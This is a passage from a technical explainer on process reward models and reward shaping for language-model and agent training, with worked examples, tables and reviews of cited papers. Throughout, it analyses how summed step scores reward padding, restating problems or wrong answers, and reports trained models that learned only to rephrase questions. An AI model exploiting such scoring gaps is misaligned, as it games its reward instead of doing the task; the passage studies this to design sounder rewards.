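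A trainer can make the totals equal by subtracting the accumulated step score when the model emits its end-of-sequence token. A solution with 2.7 points would lose all 2.7 at that moment. In the setup Han and Hu describe, the model also receives its outcome reward then. Every response therefore has a total step score of zero, and the step scores change only the timing of the reward.

That timing may still help a learning algorithm. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* that treating a whole response as one action merges its step scores and loses information about where a mistake occurred.

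The condition also covers graders that score the steps after seeing the whole response, because each response still has a single total score. If the grader is random, as when another language model supplies the scores, the equality must hold for the average total.

### A weaker condition for one outcome reward

A trainer usually uses one particular outcome reward, so the step scores only need to be safe for that reward. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the step scores, so a response's return is $R + \lambda S$. The step scores are safe only if every response that maximizes $R + \lambda S$ also maximizes $R$.

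Suppose a model can write only three responses to a maths problem. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- Response A is correct and has three steps, each scoring 0.9, for a total of 2.7.
- Response B is correct but padded to eight steps, each scoring 0.9, for a total of 7.2.
- Response C is wrong. It has nineteen steps that score 0.9 and one, containing the error, that scores 0.1, for a total of 17.2.

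The grader correctly gave the step with the error in C a very low score, but C has so many other steps that it still has the highest total.

| Weight λ | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A or B |
| 0.05 | 1.135 | 1.36 | 0.86 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.72 | B or C |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 2.44 | 3.44 | C |

Any positive weight on the step scores makes B better than A, which changes the set of optimal policies. The optimal policy still answers correctly until the weight reaches 0.1, where C's 10-point lead over B in total step score, multiplied by the weight, equals the 1 point B earns for being correct.

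The general calculation works the same way. Let $R^*$ be the best outcome reward and $S^*$ the highest total step score among the responses that achieve it. The outcome is safe if every other response $y$ satisfies

$$\lambda\,\big(S(y) - S^*\big) < R^* - R(y)$$

In other words, a response's lead in weighted step score must be smaller than its deficit in outcome reward.

$S^*$ can be hard to find because it requires knowing the highest-scoring correct response. A cruder bound avoids this. If the best outcome exceeds every lower one by at least $g$, and no two totals differ by more than $D$, then any weight $\lambda$ with $\lambda D < g$ is safe. In the example, $g = 1$ and $D = 17.2 - 2.7 = 14.5$, so the bound guarantees safety for weights below about 0.069. The true limit is 0.1. The bound is lower because it covers the case where A is the only correct response.

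Long responses make $D$ large. If the model can write up to 200 steps and each can earn up to 1 point, the totals could differ by up to 200, and the bound would guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same only for weights below 0.005.

The example also assumes that the model cannot write a longer correct response. If it could pad a correct solution to twenty steps at 0.9 each, the total would be 18, which would beat C at every weight. So when correct and wrong solutions are equally easy to pad, the optimal policy is to pad a correct answer as much as possible. A wrong answer is optimal only if it can collect more step points than any correct one, perhaps because the correct method needs an unusual step that the grader marks down. This is reassuring in theory, but it depends on a correct solution that the model might almost never write.

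### With a KL penalty

A KL penalty takes account of how likely the model was to write each response in the first place. With $R + \lambda S$ as the return, the penalised objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y) + \lambda S(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the return, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form follows from the objective and not from the choice of algorithm, such as PPO or GRPO.

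Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, give a short way to see why the formula is right. They treat the case with only an outcome reward, but the argument is the same with $R + \lambda S$ in its place. Take the logarithm of the formula and substitute it into the KL divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. After rearranging, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

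The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

For any two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Adding the step scores therefore multiplies the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,(S(y_1) - S(y_2))}{\beta}\right)$$

If all totals are equal, this factor is 1 and the optimum doesn't change. If any two totals differ, the optimum changes, and it does so for every outcome reward. This is stricter than the case without a penalty, where a given outcome reward might have gaps too large for the step scores to overcome. (A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no response is exempt because the reference never writes it.)

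B's total is 4.5 higher than A's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the odds of B over A rise by a factor of $\exp(0.05 \times 4.5 / 0.1) = \exp(2.25)$, or about 9.5. Each of the five padding steps multiplies the odds by about 1.57. A weaker penalty makes the model more sensitive to the step scores. With $\beta = 0.01$, the odds would rise by a factor of about six billion.

Suppose the reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The table shows the optimal probabilities with $\beta = 0.1$.

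| | A | B | C | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Optimum, λ = 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.002% | 99.998% |
| Optimum, λ = 0.05 | 38.3% | 60.5% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Optimum, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 24.6% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Optimum, λ = 0.2 | almost 0% | 0.002% | 99.998% | 0.002% |

With a penalty, the change is gradual instead of a sharp switch at a weight of 0.1. A weight of 0.05 did not harm the outcome without a penalty, but with one it already makes the wrong answer about 600 times as likely as it would be without step scores. The wrong answer becomes the most likely response at a weight of about 0.089 rather than 0.1, because the reference model wrote C three times as often as B.

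With the penalty, C can also remain more likely than the twenty-step correct solution, even though that solution has a higher return. At a weight of 0.1, the difference in return (2.8 against 1.72) multiplies the solution's odds over C by about 49,000. That isn't enough if the reference model writes the solution less than once in about 160,000 responses.

Padding can grow without limit in a similar way. Suppose that after a correct solution, and after each extra step, the reference model adds a redundant step half the time and otherwise stops. It adds one redundant step on average. If each redundant step scores 0.9, the optimum with $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ adds about 3.6 on average. If the reference model continued more than about 64% of the time, the factor of 1.57 gained with each step would outweigh the falling reference probability, and the longest responses the trainer allows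 would become the most likely.

### When tools and users respond unpredictably

Ji and colleagues note that a tool with no randomness leaves the transitions deterministic, so everything above still applies. But a booking site may be down, or a user may change their mind. The agent then can't choose a complete history of actions and replies the way a model chooses a complete response. It can only choose actions, which make some histories more likely than others.

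The invariance theorem survives this change. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove it for a controller that decides what a language model agent should do next: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model itself stays fixed. The step rewards telescope on every history, whatever the tools reply, so averaging over histories gives

$$J_\Phi(\pi) = J_G(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_0(s_0)]$$

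where $J_G$ is the expected task score and $J_\Phi$ is the expected return with step rewards. The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so the best policies are the same. A KL penalty doesn't affect this argument, because the penalty is the same in both objectives.

Unpredictable replies also slightly loosen the condition on totals, because the total step score only has to have the same average under every policy, rather than be equal for every complete history. If a grader gives points when a website happens to load quickly, and every policy visits the same sites, some histories earn more than others but no policy gains an advantage. This resembles the exception Grześ found for step rewards whose average is the same for every action.

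Equal averages are also necessary for the step rewards to be safe for every outcome reward. Suppose some policy has a higher average total step reward than another, and let the outcome reward be minus half the total step reward. Under the outcome reward alone, the best policies have the lowest average total. Adding the step rewards makes the combined reward plus half the total, so the best policies are now those with the highest average total.

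For one given outcome reward, the condition has to compare actions instead of finished responses. This is the ordering condition of Wu and colleagues, which the definition of a harmless change relied on earlier:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h)$ is the set of best actions under the step-scored objective and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ is the set of best actions for the outcome.

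This condition can fail when the grader sees too little of the history. Suppose a travel assistant has just found a hotel for £120 a night. If the user set a limit of £150 earlier in the conversation, the assistant should book it. If the limit was £100, it should keep searching. If the grader sees only the latest tool reply and the next action, and the two conversations would continue in the same way, each action gets the same total score in both. The same action therefore scores best in both conversations, even though it is wrong in one of them. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if two histories have the same available actions and the same values under the step scores, but no action is best for the outcome in both, the step scores fail on at least one of them.

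Wu and colleagues also give a margin bound for agents. It assumes that the best action at each history beats every worse one by at least some gap in expected outcome. If the step-scored value of every action differs from its outcome value by less than half that gap, the best action under the step scores is also best for the outcome. The errors on any two actions then add up to less than the gap, so they can't make a worse action score higher than the best one.

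This margin can be much smaller for agents than for text. For text with a pass-or-fail outcome and no randomness, a correct response scores a full point more than a wrong one. But if an agent chooses between a booking site that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 85% of the time, the expected scores differ by only 0.05, and a small bonus for using a particular tool could reverse the choice.

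Yi and Song use a very simple case to show how a bonus for an action can change the optimal policy. The controller can submit its work, which leads to a good result worth 1, or check it, which leads to a bad result worth 0. Any bonus above 1 for checking makes checking optimal. This proves that such bonuses can do harm, but the example is artificial because a check seldom ruins the work and the bonus has to be larger than the value of the task.

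With more realistic numbers, a much smaller bonus can change the optimal policy. Suppose the work is already correct and checking it carries a 5% risk that the user gives up waiting. Submitting at once is worth 1 point. Checking first is worth 0.95 points on average, so a bonus of 0.1 raises it to 1.05 and makes the unnecessary check optimal. If the work probably contained an error, the same check might be worth the delay, but a flat bonus adds the same amount in both cases.

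Yi and Song trained their controller on final task scores alone, with no bonus for checking. The number of episodes with a check before submission still rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080 across six kinds of task. Forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points in eight settings. The trained controller gained 18.2 points on shop customer-service tasks and 13.2 on database tasks, but lost up to 1.3 points in three other settings. It also gained 10 points on coding, where the scoring gave credit for checking. Each setting had only 20 test tasks. The comparison is still some evidence that checks help in particular situations, and that a controller can learn to use them without a separate reward for each one.

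## Which kinds of step score preserve the optimum, and which alter it?

A step score for a line of algebra can measure whether the line is correct, how likely the solution now looks to succeed, or how much the line raised that likelihood. These scores may be similar for a single line but add up to very different totals over a whole response, and the totals determine whether the optimal policy changes.

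### Correctness labels

A correctness label records whether a step is right, regardless of what follows it. People supplied such labels for PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to predict these labels. If a trainer sums the predictions, every step that looks right raises the total, which is why C, the twenty-step wrong solution, had a higher total than the correct responses A and B.

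Even with a perfect grader, summing step scores can change the optimum, because the sum measures how many correct steps the model wrote. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong step scores 0, A totals 3, B totals 8 and C totals 19. C then becomes optimal once the weight on the step scores exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09.

Moving the zero point helps. If a correct step scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1, A and B total 0 and C totals −1, so no weight makes C optimal. No response can total more than 0, so a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one that has no wrong steps. The optimal set still shrinks, because correct answers that contain a wrong step are no longer optimal.

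This scheme fails if the grader penalizes steps that every correct solution needs. If each correct solution contains four such steps, a blank response scores higher than all of them once the weight exceeds 0.25.

### The estimated chance of success

Human labels are expensive, so many trainers instead estimate how often a model succeeds from a given point. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish. The trainer samples several completions of a partial solution and scores its last step by the fraction that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75.

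This estimates the value $V^\mu(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text after step $t$ and $\mu$ is the policy that writes the completions. Setlur and colleagues call $\mu$ the prover when it differs from the model being trained.

Suppose a prover solves the problem 70% of the time when it starts from scratch. A's three steps raise this to 80%, 90% and 100%. B takes the same three steps and then adds five redundant ones, each of which leaves the chance at 100%. C restates the problem nineteen times, which leaves the chance at 70%, and then makes an error that reduces it to 0%. The value scores total 2.7 for A, 7.7 for B and 13.3 for C.

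C wins by staying in a promising position. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar result in training. When the value scores came from strong provers, models learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem and each rephrasing therefore earns a high score.

Value scores can also fail when padding is impossible. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) constructs a task in which every solution has exactly two steps. If the task were a maths problem with partial credit, the model would start with either a substitution or a formula, then finish either carefully or carelessly. The prover would always start with the substitution and finish carelessly.

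| Solution | Outcome | Sum of value scores | Sum of the prover's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, careful finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Substitution, careless finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Formula, careful finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Formula, careless finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The substitution is the better start, but the prover never succeeds from it, so it gets a value score of 0. The formula gets 1/2. A model that maximises the sum of value scores therefore chooses the formula and earns 2/3 instead of 1.

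Jia and colleagues conclude that using value functions as rewards is "theoretically incorrect". It isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimum, but their theorem proves only that a bad case exists, and in that case the value scores replace the outcome reward. If the trainer adds them to the outcome reward instead, the formula becomes optimal only at a weight above 2. With a perfect prover and solutions of equal length, the sum would do no harm, because the chance of success stays at its maximum along the best path.

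### Progress

Progress is the change in the chance of success from one step to the next:

$$F_t = V^\mu(s_t) - V^\mu(s_{t-1})$$

For text without tools, this equals the prover's advantage for the step. Setlur and colleagues prefer advantage to value partly because value also depends on the position the step started from. A search that keeps only the few highest-valued partial solutions may therefore keep a step that cut the chance of success by 0.05 and discard one that raised it by 0.20, if the harmful step started from a better position.

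Over a response with $n$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t = V^\mu(s_n) - V^\mu(s_0) = R(y) - V^\mu(s_0)$$

The last equality holds only if the trainer sets the value of a finished response to its true outcome. A then earns 0.1 three times, for a total of 0.3. B also earns 0.3, with nothing for its padding. C earns nothing for its restatements and loses 0.7 at the end. A and B, the correct responses, tie and lead C by 1 point, as they do on the outcome alone.

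These totals are not equal, which seems to break the condition for text generation. That condition covers step scores that stay fixed whatever the outcome reward is. Progress is calculated from the outcome reward and moves with it, so nobody can construct an outcome reward that opposes it. Adding progress with weight $\lambda$ gives a return of

$$(1+\lambda)R(y) - \lambda V^\mu(s_0)$$

which ranks responses exactly as $R$ does. A strict potential-based version would instead set the final potential to zero. A would then earn 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, and all three responses would total −0.7.

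With a KL penalty, the strict version leaves the optimum unchanged, but adding progress that ends in the true outcome multiplies the outcome reward by $1+\lambda$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1+\lambda$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of $\lambda = 1$ cuts the optimal chance of writing C from about 0.002% to about one in a billion, while A remains six times as likely as B. Few trainers would mind this change. If this kind of progress replaces the outcome reward instead of being added to it, the optimum stays the same.

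### Why any prover will do, in theory

Jia and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers tasks with unpredictable tools. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected outcome of policy $\pi$, and let $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ be its expected return when the only rewards are the advantages of some other policy $\mu$. Then

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

This is because, if control passes from $\mu$ to $\pi$ one step at a time, each handover changes the expected outcome by the average advantage of the action that $\pi$ takes there. These changes add up to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the same policies are best for both objectives. This holds even when $\mu$ is terrible. In the last column of the table, the prover scores zero on the task, yet its advantages add up to the right outcome for every solution.

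The result assumes exact advantages. If a PRM predicts progress directly and each prediction is off by up to 0.01, the total over twenty steps can be off by 0.2. Two policies could then be ranked in the wrong order even if their true outcomes differ by almost 0.4. Subtracting consecutive predictions from one fixed value model is safer, because an error at an intermediate step is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels in the total.

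If the trainer uses the PRM's score for the finished response instead of checking the answer, any error in that score doesn't cancel, because the total reward is that score minus a constant. A wrong answer that the PRM rates at 0.95 then gets a higher total reward than a right one that it rates at 0.9.

### Progress that counts only once

The method in *Rewarding Progress* isn't quite the one the theorem covers. Setlur and colleagues train their model $\pi$ with both outcome rewards and a prover's progress, and their update weights each step by

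$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the progress term. A step therefore gets credit for its effect on the eventual outcome, plus its own progress. If progress were an ordinary reward, the step would also get credit for all the progress that came later.

This omission gives the method its effect. A step's own progress plus later progress averages $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so including later progress would make the expected update point in the same direction as training on the outcome alone. For the same reason, the model's own advantages would add nothing new as the progress term, so Setlur and colleagues reject them.

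But leaving out the later progress also removes the guarantee. If the model in the two-step task has already learned to finish carefully, the substitution has an outcome value of 1 and no progress, while the formula has an outcome value of 2/3 and progress of 1/2. The update compares 1 with $2/3 + \alpha/2$, so it favours the formula whenever $\alpha$ is above 2/3. Choosing by progress alone would also favour the formula. The prover has to distinguish reasonably well between the steps that matter for the model in training, and Setlur and colleagues similarly warn against provers whose judgements conflict too strongly with the model's own advantages.

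*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses progress to train agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. It runs several attempts at the same task and sets the potential of each observation to the average return of the attempts that passed through it. In one failed attempt to put a heated mug in a cabinet, the agent opened the cabinet but then went to a countertop. Progress gives opening the cabinet more credit than a useless move in another failed attempt, although both attempts ended with the same score.

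The last step uses the true final reward, so with the default setting of no discount, the raw scores add up to the outcome minus a starting value. Zheng and colleagues then subtract the average of the scores from the same observation and divide by their standard deviation, so the intermediate values no longer cancel. For example, changes of +0.2 and −0.2 add up to zero, but if the averages are zero and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, they become +2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5. Zheng and colleagues don't claim policy invariance for the normalized scores.

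### Scores from a model's own probabilities

A language model's probabilities can supply step scores without a separate grader. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with only an outcome reward, gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = R(y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose each token's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the scores add up to the outcome minus an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, A and B each total 0.036 and C totals −0.964, so the gap is again 1 point.

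These scores measure a form of progress. If the value of a partial response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the reference model's completions, then each token's score is the change in that value. Jia and colleagues likewise note that the log-ratio combines rewards and values, and refer readers to *From r to Q\** (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) for the details.

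Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes such scores easy to obtain. It trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and treats the log-ratio of a whole response as its implied reward. Implicit process reward models, such as the one in PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025), use a similar log-ratio to score the steps of the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues observe that these methods still depend heavily on true outcome rewards.

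That dependence is understandable, because the identity holds only for a scoring model that is exactly optimal for the reward. Small errors can accumulate over a long response. Suppose the scoring model is 5% more likely than the reference to write each token of a certain style, for no good reason. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-ratio reaches about 49. With $\beta = 0.1$, the style adds 4.9 points to the score, nearly five times the reward for a correct answer.

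Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, use log-ratios differently. Theirs come from the model in training, and they serve as a cost. The usual GRPO penalty charges each token only for its own departure from the reference model. Yao and colleagues show that the true gradient of the KL penalty also charges a token for the departures that follow it:

$$-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

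If a token has a log-ratio of 0.1 and the later log-ratios add up to 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the token's penalty is 0.21 when the later ones are included, instead of 0.01. These token-level terms don't alter the optimum of the penalised objective, because they are part of its gradient. Adding them on top of a complete KL penalty would double $\beta$. Yao and colleagues add them after GRPO has normalised the outcome rewards, because adding them earlier would change the balance between reward and penalty.

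### Sharing out one final score

Another approach divides the final score among the steps. *Dense Reward for Free* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) does this for tokens, using the reward model's attention weights. If the shares $w_t$ add up to 1, the step rewards $w_t R(y)$ add up to $R(y)$. Suppose a response scores 0.8 and its three sentences receive 10%, 60% and 30% of that. Their rewards are 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, and the return is still 0.8.

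When the shares replace the final score, every response keeps its return, so the optimum stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. When the shares are added to the final score, they scale the outcome, as progress does. A discount invalidates the result, though, because late credit then counts for less and the model could gain by writing text that receives credit early.

Jia and colleagues analyse a version that learns a reward for each step, fitted so that the rewards across a response sum as closely as possible to its known final score. Whether this preserves the optimum depends on how accurate the fit is, including on kinds of response that the data barely cover.

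Because the fit concerns only the sum, individual scores can be badly wrong. A sound step could get −5 and a mistaken one +5 without affecting the total. Fixed shares can also be wrong, since they could give most of the credit to the worst sentence of a good answer. Redistribution preserves the optimum whether or not the step scores reflect the quality of the steps.

### Ways of combining scores

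So far we have summed the step scores, but a trainer can combine them in other ways and give the result as a reward at the end. The combined score then replaces $S(y)$ in the condition. This table uses the original scores, in which every step gets 0.9 except the error in C, which gets 0.1. The last column adds the combined score to the outcome reward at full weight.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best response with the outcome added |
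|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.2 | C |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | A or B |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A or B |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.01 | A |
| Sum, paid only if the answer is right | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0 | B |

The sum changes the optimum harmfully, by making a wrong answer optimal. The product and the gated sum only break the tie between A and B, in opposite directions. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so it favours short solutions. It also rewards merging steps. If A's three lines became one line that still scored 0.9, the product would rise from 0.73 to 0.9.

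The mean and the minimum leave the optimal set unchanged here only because A and B tie on both. If one of A's steps scored 0.8, B would be the only optimum. The set changes in the broad sense whenever the combined score differs between two correct responses.

Response length matters much less when step scores are combined by taking their mean, minimum or product instead of their sum. If each step score lies between 0 and 1, so does the combined score, however long the response is. For text with a pass-or-fail outcome, any weight below 1 on the combined score therefore keeps a wrong answer from becoming optimal, provided that a correct one is available. For a sum of up to 200 steps, the same reasoning guarantees this only for weights below 0.005.

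Within that limit, the rules have different weaknesses. C's mean of 0.86 is close to the 0.9 of the correct answers because of the same dilution that the models in *ScalePRM* exploited. The minimum can't be diluted, but it ignores every step except the worst, so if the grader wrongly gives one step a low score, that score becomes the score of an otherwise excellent solution.

### The minimum as a training objective

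Cheng and colleagues build their method, PURE, on the minimum. Its objective for the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum as its return, and later steps get zero. To fit this into ordinary training code, which sums rewards, Cheng and colleagues replace each score with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

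so that low scores get more weight. The temperature $T$ controls how close the sum comes to the true minimum. For C, the transformed scores add up to about 0.82 at $T = 1$, hardly below the mean, and to about 0.11 at $T = 0.1$. The objective is therefore a minimum only when $T$ is small compared with the differences between scores.

The paper illustrates the change with a failed solution that has three steps of planning followed by six steps of working. With plain summation, the nine scores add up to 2.54, but the planning steps alone add up to 2.71, so a model would do better to plan and then stop. Cheng and colleagues present the minimum as the remedy, and it does remove the reward for adding ever more planning. But stopping after the planning still scores higher, with a minimum of 0.75 compared with −0.70 for the whole solution, because an additional step can lower a minimum but never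 raise it.

An outcome reward is needed to make the model finish, and one version of PURE includes one at equal weight with the PRM's score. The PRM's step scores in this illustration range from −0.70 to 0.99, so the lowest step scores of two answers can differ by as much as 1.69. The crude bound therefore guarantees a correct optimum only if the weight on the PRM's score is below about 0.59. At equal weight, a wrong answer could receive the highest total reward if the PRM gave a low score to some step in every correct answer.

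### Testing a published invariance claim

A bonus paid only for correct answers looks like the safest rule, and one paper claims that it changes nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train a "thinking reward model" to judge whether a complete reasoning trace is coherent and free of redundant work. They combine its score $r_t$ with a verdict $r_v$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

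$$r = r_v\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\mathrm{Sigmoid}(r_t)\big)$$

The sigmoid function maps the thinking score to a value between 0 and 1. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong one earns 0. According to the paper's theorem, this reward has the same set of optimal policies as $r_v$ alone.

A counterexample to this claim is a pair of correct responses whose thinking scores are 0.9 and 0.5 after the sigmoid. Both earn 1 under the verdict alone, so both are optimal. They earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the combined reward, so only the one with the higher thinking score remains optimal.

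The proof in the appendix sets each state's potential to the thinking score of the text so far if the final answer is right, and to zero otherwise. The differences between successive potentials then telescope to the thinking score of the finished response, which varies between responses. Grześ identified this problem with final potentials. The Bellman argument that follows is valid only if the final potential is zero, but that would make the bonus disappear. The proof also drops the requirement that the answer be right. With that requirement, the potential isn't a function of the state, because a half-written solution may still lead to a right or wrong answer.

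The gate is therefore what preserves the optimum here, and the potential theorem plays no part. Since any right answer scores at least 0.8 and any wrong one scores zero, every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the verdict. The converse is false because the combined reward breaks ties in favour of tidy reasoning, which seems to be what Zhang and colleagues wanted.

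Even this weaker guarantee holds only if the model can choose a right answer with certainty. The agent from the earlier example can use a booking site that succeeds 90% of the time or one that succeeds 85% of the time. If the more reliable site leads to untidy reasoning that scores 0.4, and the other leads to reasoning that scores 0.9, the expected rewards are $0.90 \times 0.88 = 0.79$ and $0.85 \times 0.98 = 0.83$, so the less reliable site becomes optimal. A model that can't solve every maths problem faces a similar trade-off between accuracy and style. In the extreme case, 81% accuracy with near-perfect thinking scores earns more reward than 100% accuracy with scores near zero.

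The following table assumes that the trainer adds each score to a pass-or-fail outcome reward, with no discount and no KL penalty.

| Score | Total over a response | Effect on the optimum | Error that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness labels, summed | Number of correct steps | Favours length; can make a wrong answer optimal | None needed: perfect labels do it |
| Penalties for wrong steps only | Minus the number of errors | Breaks ties towards error-free solutions | Penalising steps that every correct solution needs |
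| Chance of success, summed | Sum of the values along the way | Favours lingering in promising states; can make a wrong answer optimal | None needed; a poor prover adds further errors |
| Progress | Outcome minus a constant | Unchanged | Guessing the final value, or crediting each step only with its own progress |
| Log-ratios of an optimal model | Outcome minus a constant | Unchanged | A poorly fitted model, whose errors add up over tokens |
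| Shares of the final score | The outcome | Unchanged | Adding a discount, or fitting the shares badly |
| Mean or minimum | Between the lowest and highest step score | Breaks ties; harmful only at large weights | A wrong answer with no low-scoring step; for the mean, also dilution |
| Product of scores from 0 to 1 | Falls as steps accumulate | Breaks ties towards short answers; harmful only at large weights | Merging steps to hide weak ones |
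| Bonus only for right answers | The bonus, or zero | Breaks ties among right answers | A wrong verdict, or success that depends on chance |

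## What has happened when models were trained on step scores?

When a model gets worse while training on step scores, the measured reward helps identify the cause. If the reward rises as accuracy falls, the model is finding behaviour that earns more reward than solving the task. The scorer may be making mistakes, or accurate step scores may add up to a higher total for the wrong behaviour. If the reward falls too, a changed optimum is not enough to explain the decline, because the model is also doing worse on the training objective.

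### A task with a known best policy

Most experiments leave some doubt about which policy is optimal, but Wu and colleagues used a task small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. The agent had to identify one of four hidden targets using six tools. Each tool returned one of three results, and the prompt gave the probability of each result for each target. In training, the agent could make at most two, three or four calls, depending on the task, and each call used 1 or 2 units of a limited budget. A right answer earned 1 point, less 0.5% to 4% for every unit used, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The probabilities and the deductions for calls changed from task to task, so the agent couldn't memorise a fixed sequence of calls.

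The best policy, which Wu and colleagues call Bayes DP (for dynamic programming), considers every call the agent could still make. A more short-sighted policy, the knowledge gradient (KG), chooses each call as if the agent had to answer immediately afterwards. For example, one tool might show which of two pairs contains the target. This raises the chance of a right guess only to 50%, but a second tool could then identify the target. A shortcut tool might raise the chance to 55% but not help with later calls. KG takes the shortcut, while Bayes DP starts with the tool that identifies the pair. On 256 sample tasks, Bayes DP averaged 0.770 points and KG averaged 0.716.

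Wu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with three different rewards:

- The outcome reward was the score for the final answer.
- The one-step process reward scored how much each call raised confidence in the answer, after allowing for the call's cost. It replaced the outcome reward, and each action got credit only for its own score.
- The outcome-preserving process reward added potential-based shaping to the outcome reward. The potential was the current confidence plus a deliberate distortion of up to 0.05, and it was zero at the end of the episode.

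They compared the trained models with the candidate policies at 4,096 points where the candidates disagreed. The table gives the total variation distance, which is 0 if two policies give every action the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. The last two columns cover another 1,024 points, where Bayes DP and KG each have one clearly best action and the two actions differ.

| Training reward | Distance to Bayes DP | Distance to KG | Agreed with Bayes DP | Agreed with KG |
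|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.043 | 0.182 | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process | 0.219 | 0.047 | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Outcome-preserving process | 0.046 | 0.184 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The model trained on the outcome-preserving reward received a score at every step, yet it behaved almost exactly like the model trained on outcomes. Training on the one-step reward produced a short-sighted model, which averaged 0.710 points, compared with 0.752 for the model trained on the outcome-preserving reward.

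This is strong evidence that the optimum changed. In the exact calculation, the one-step reward broke the ordering condition at 41.3% of the 4,096 points, meaning that some inferior action scored at least as well as the best one. The model also learned to follow its reward. Where one action was clearly best under the one-step reward, the model chose it 95.7% of the time. The outcome-trained model did about as well on its own reward (96.9%).

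Wu and colleagues could read the probabilities of the four targets from both models' internal activations with similar accuracy, so the one-step model's short-sightedness was not due to a failure to interpret the evidence. The models differed in how they used this information. When the experimenters raised the number of remaining calls from two to four and kept the evidence the same, the outcome-trained model's action probabilities shifted by 0.187 on the same distance scale. The one-step model's shifted by only 0.021, as expected if it had learned to ignore later calls.

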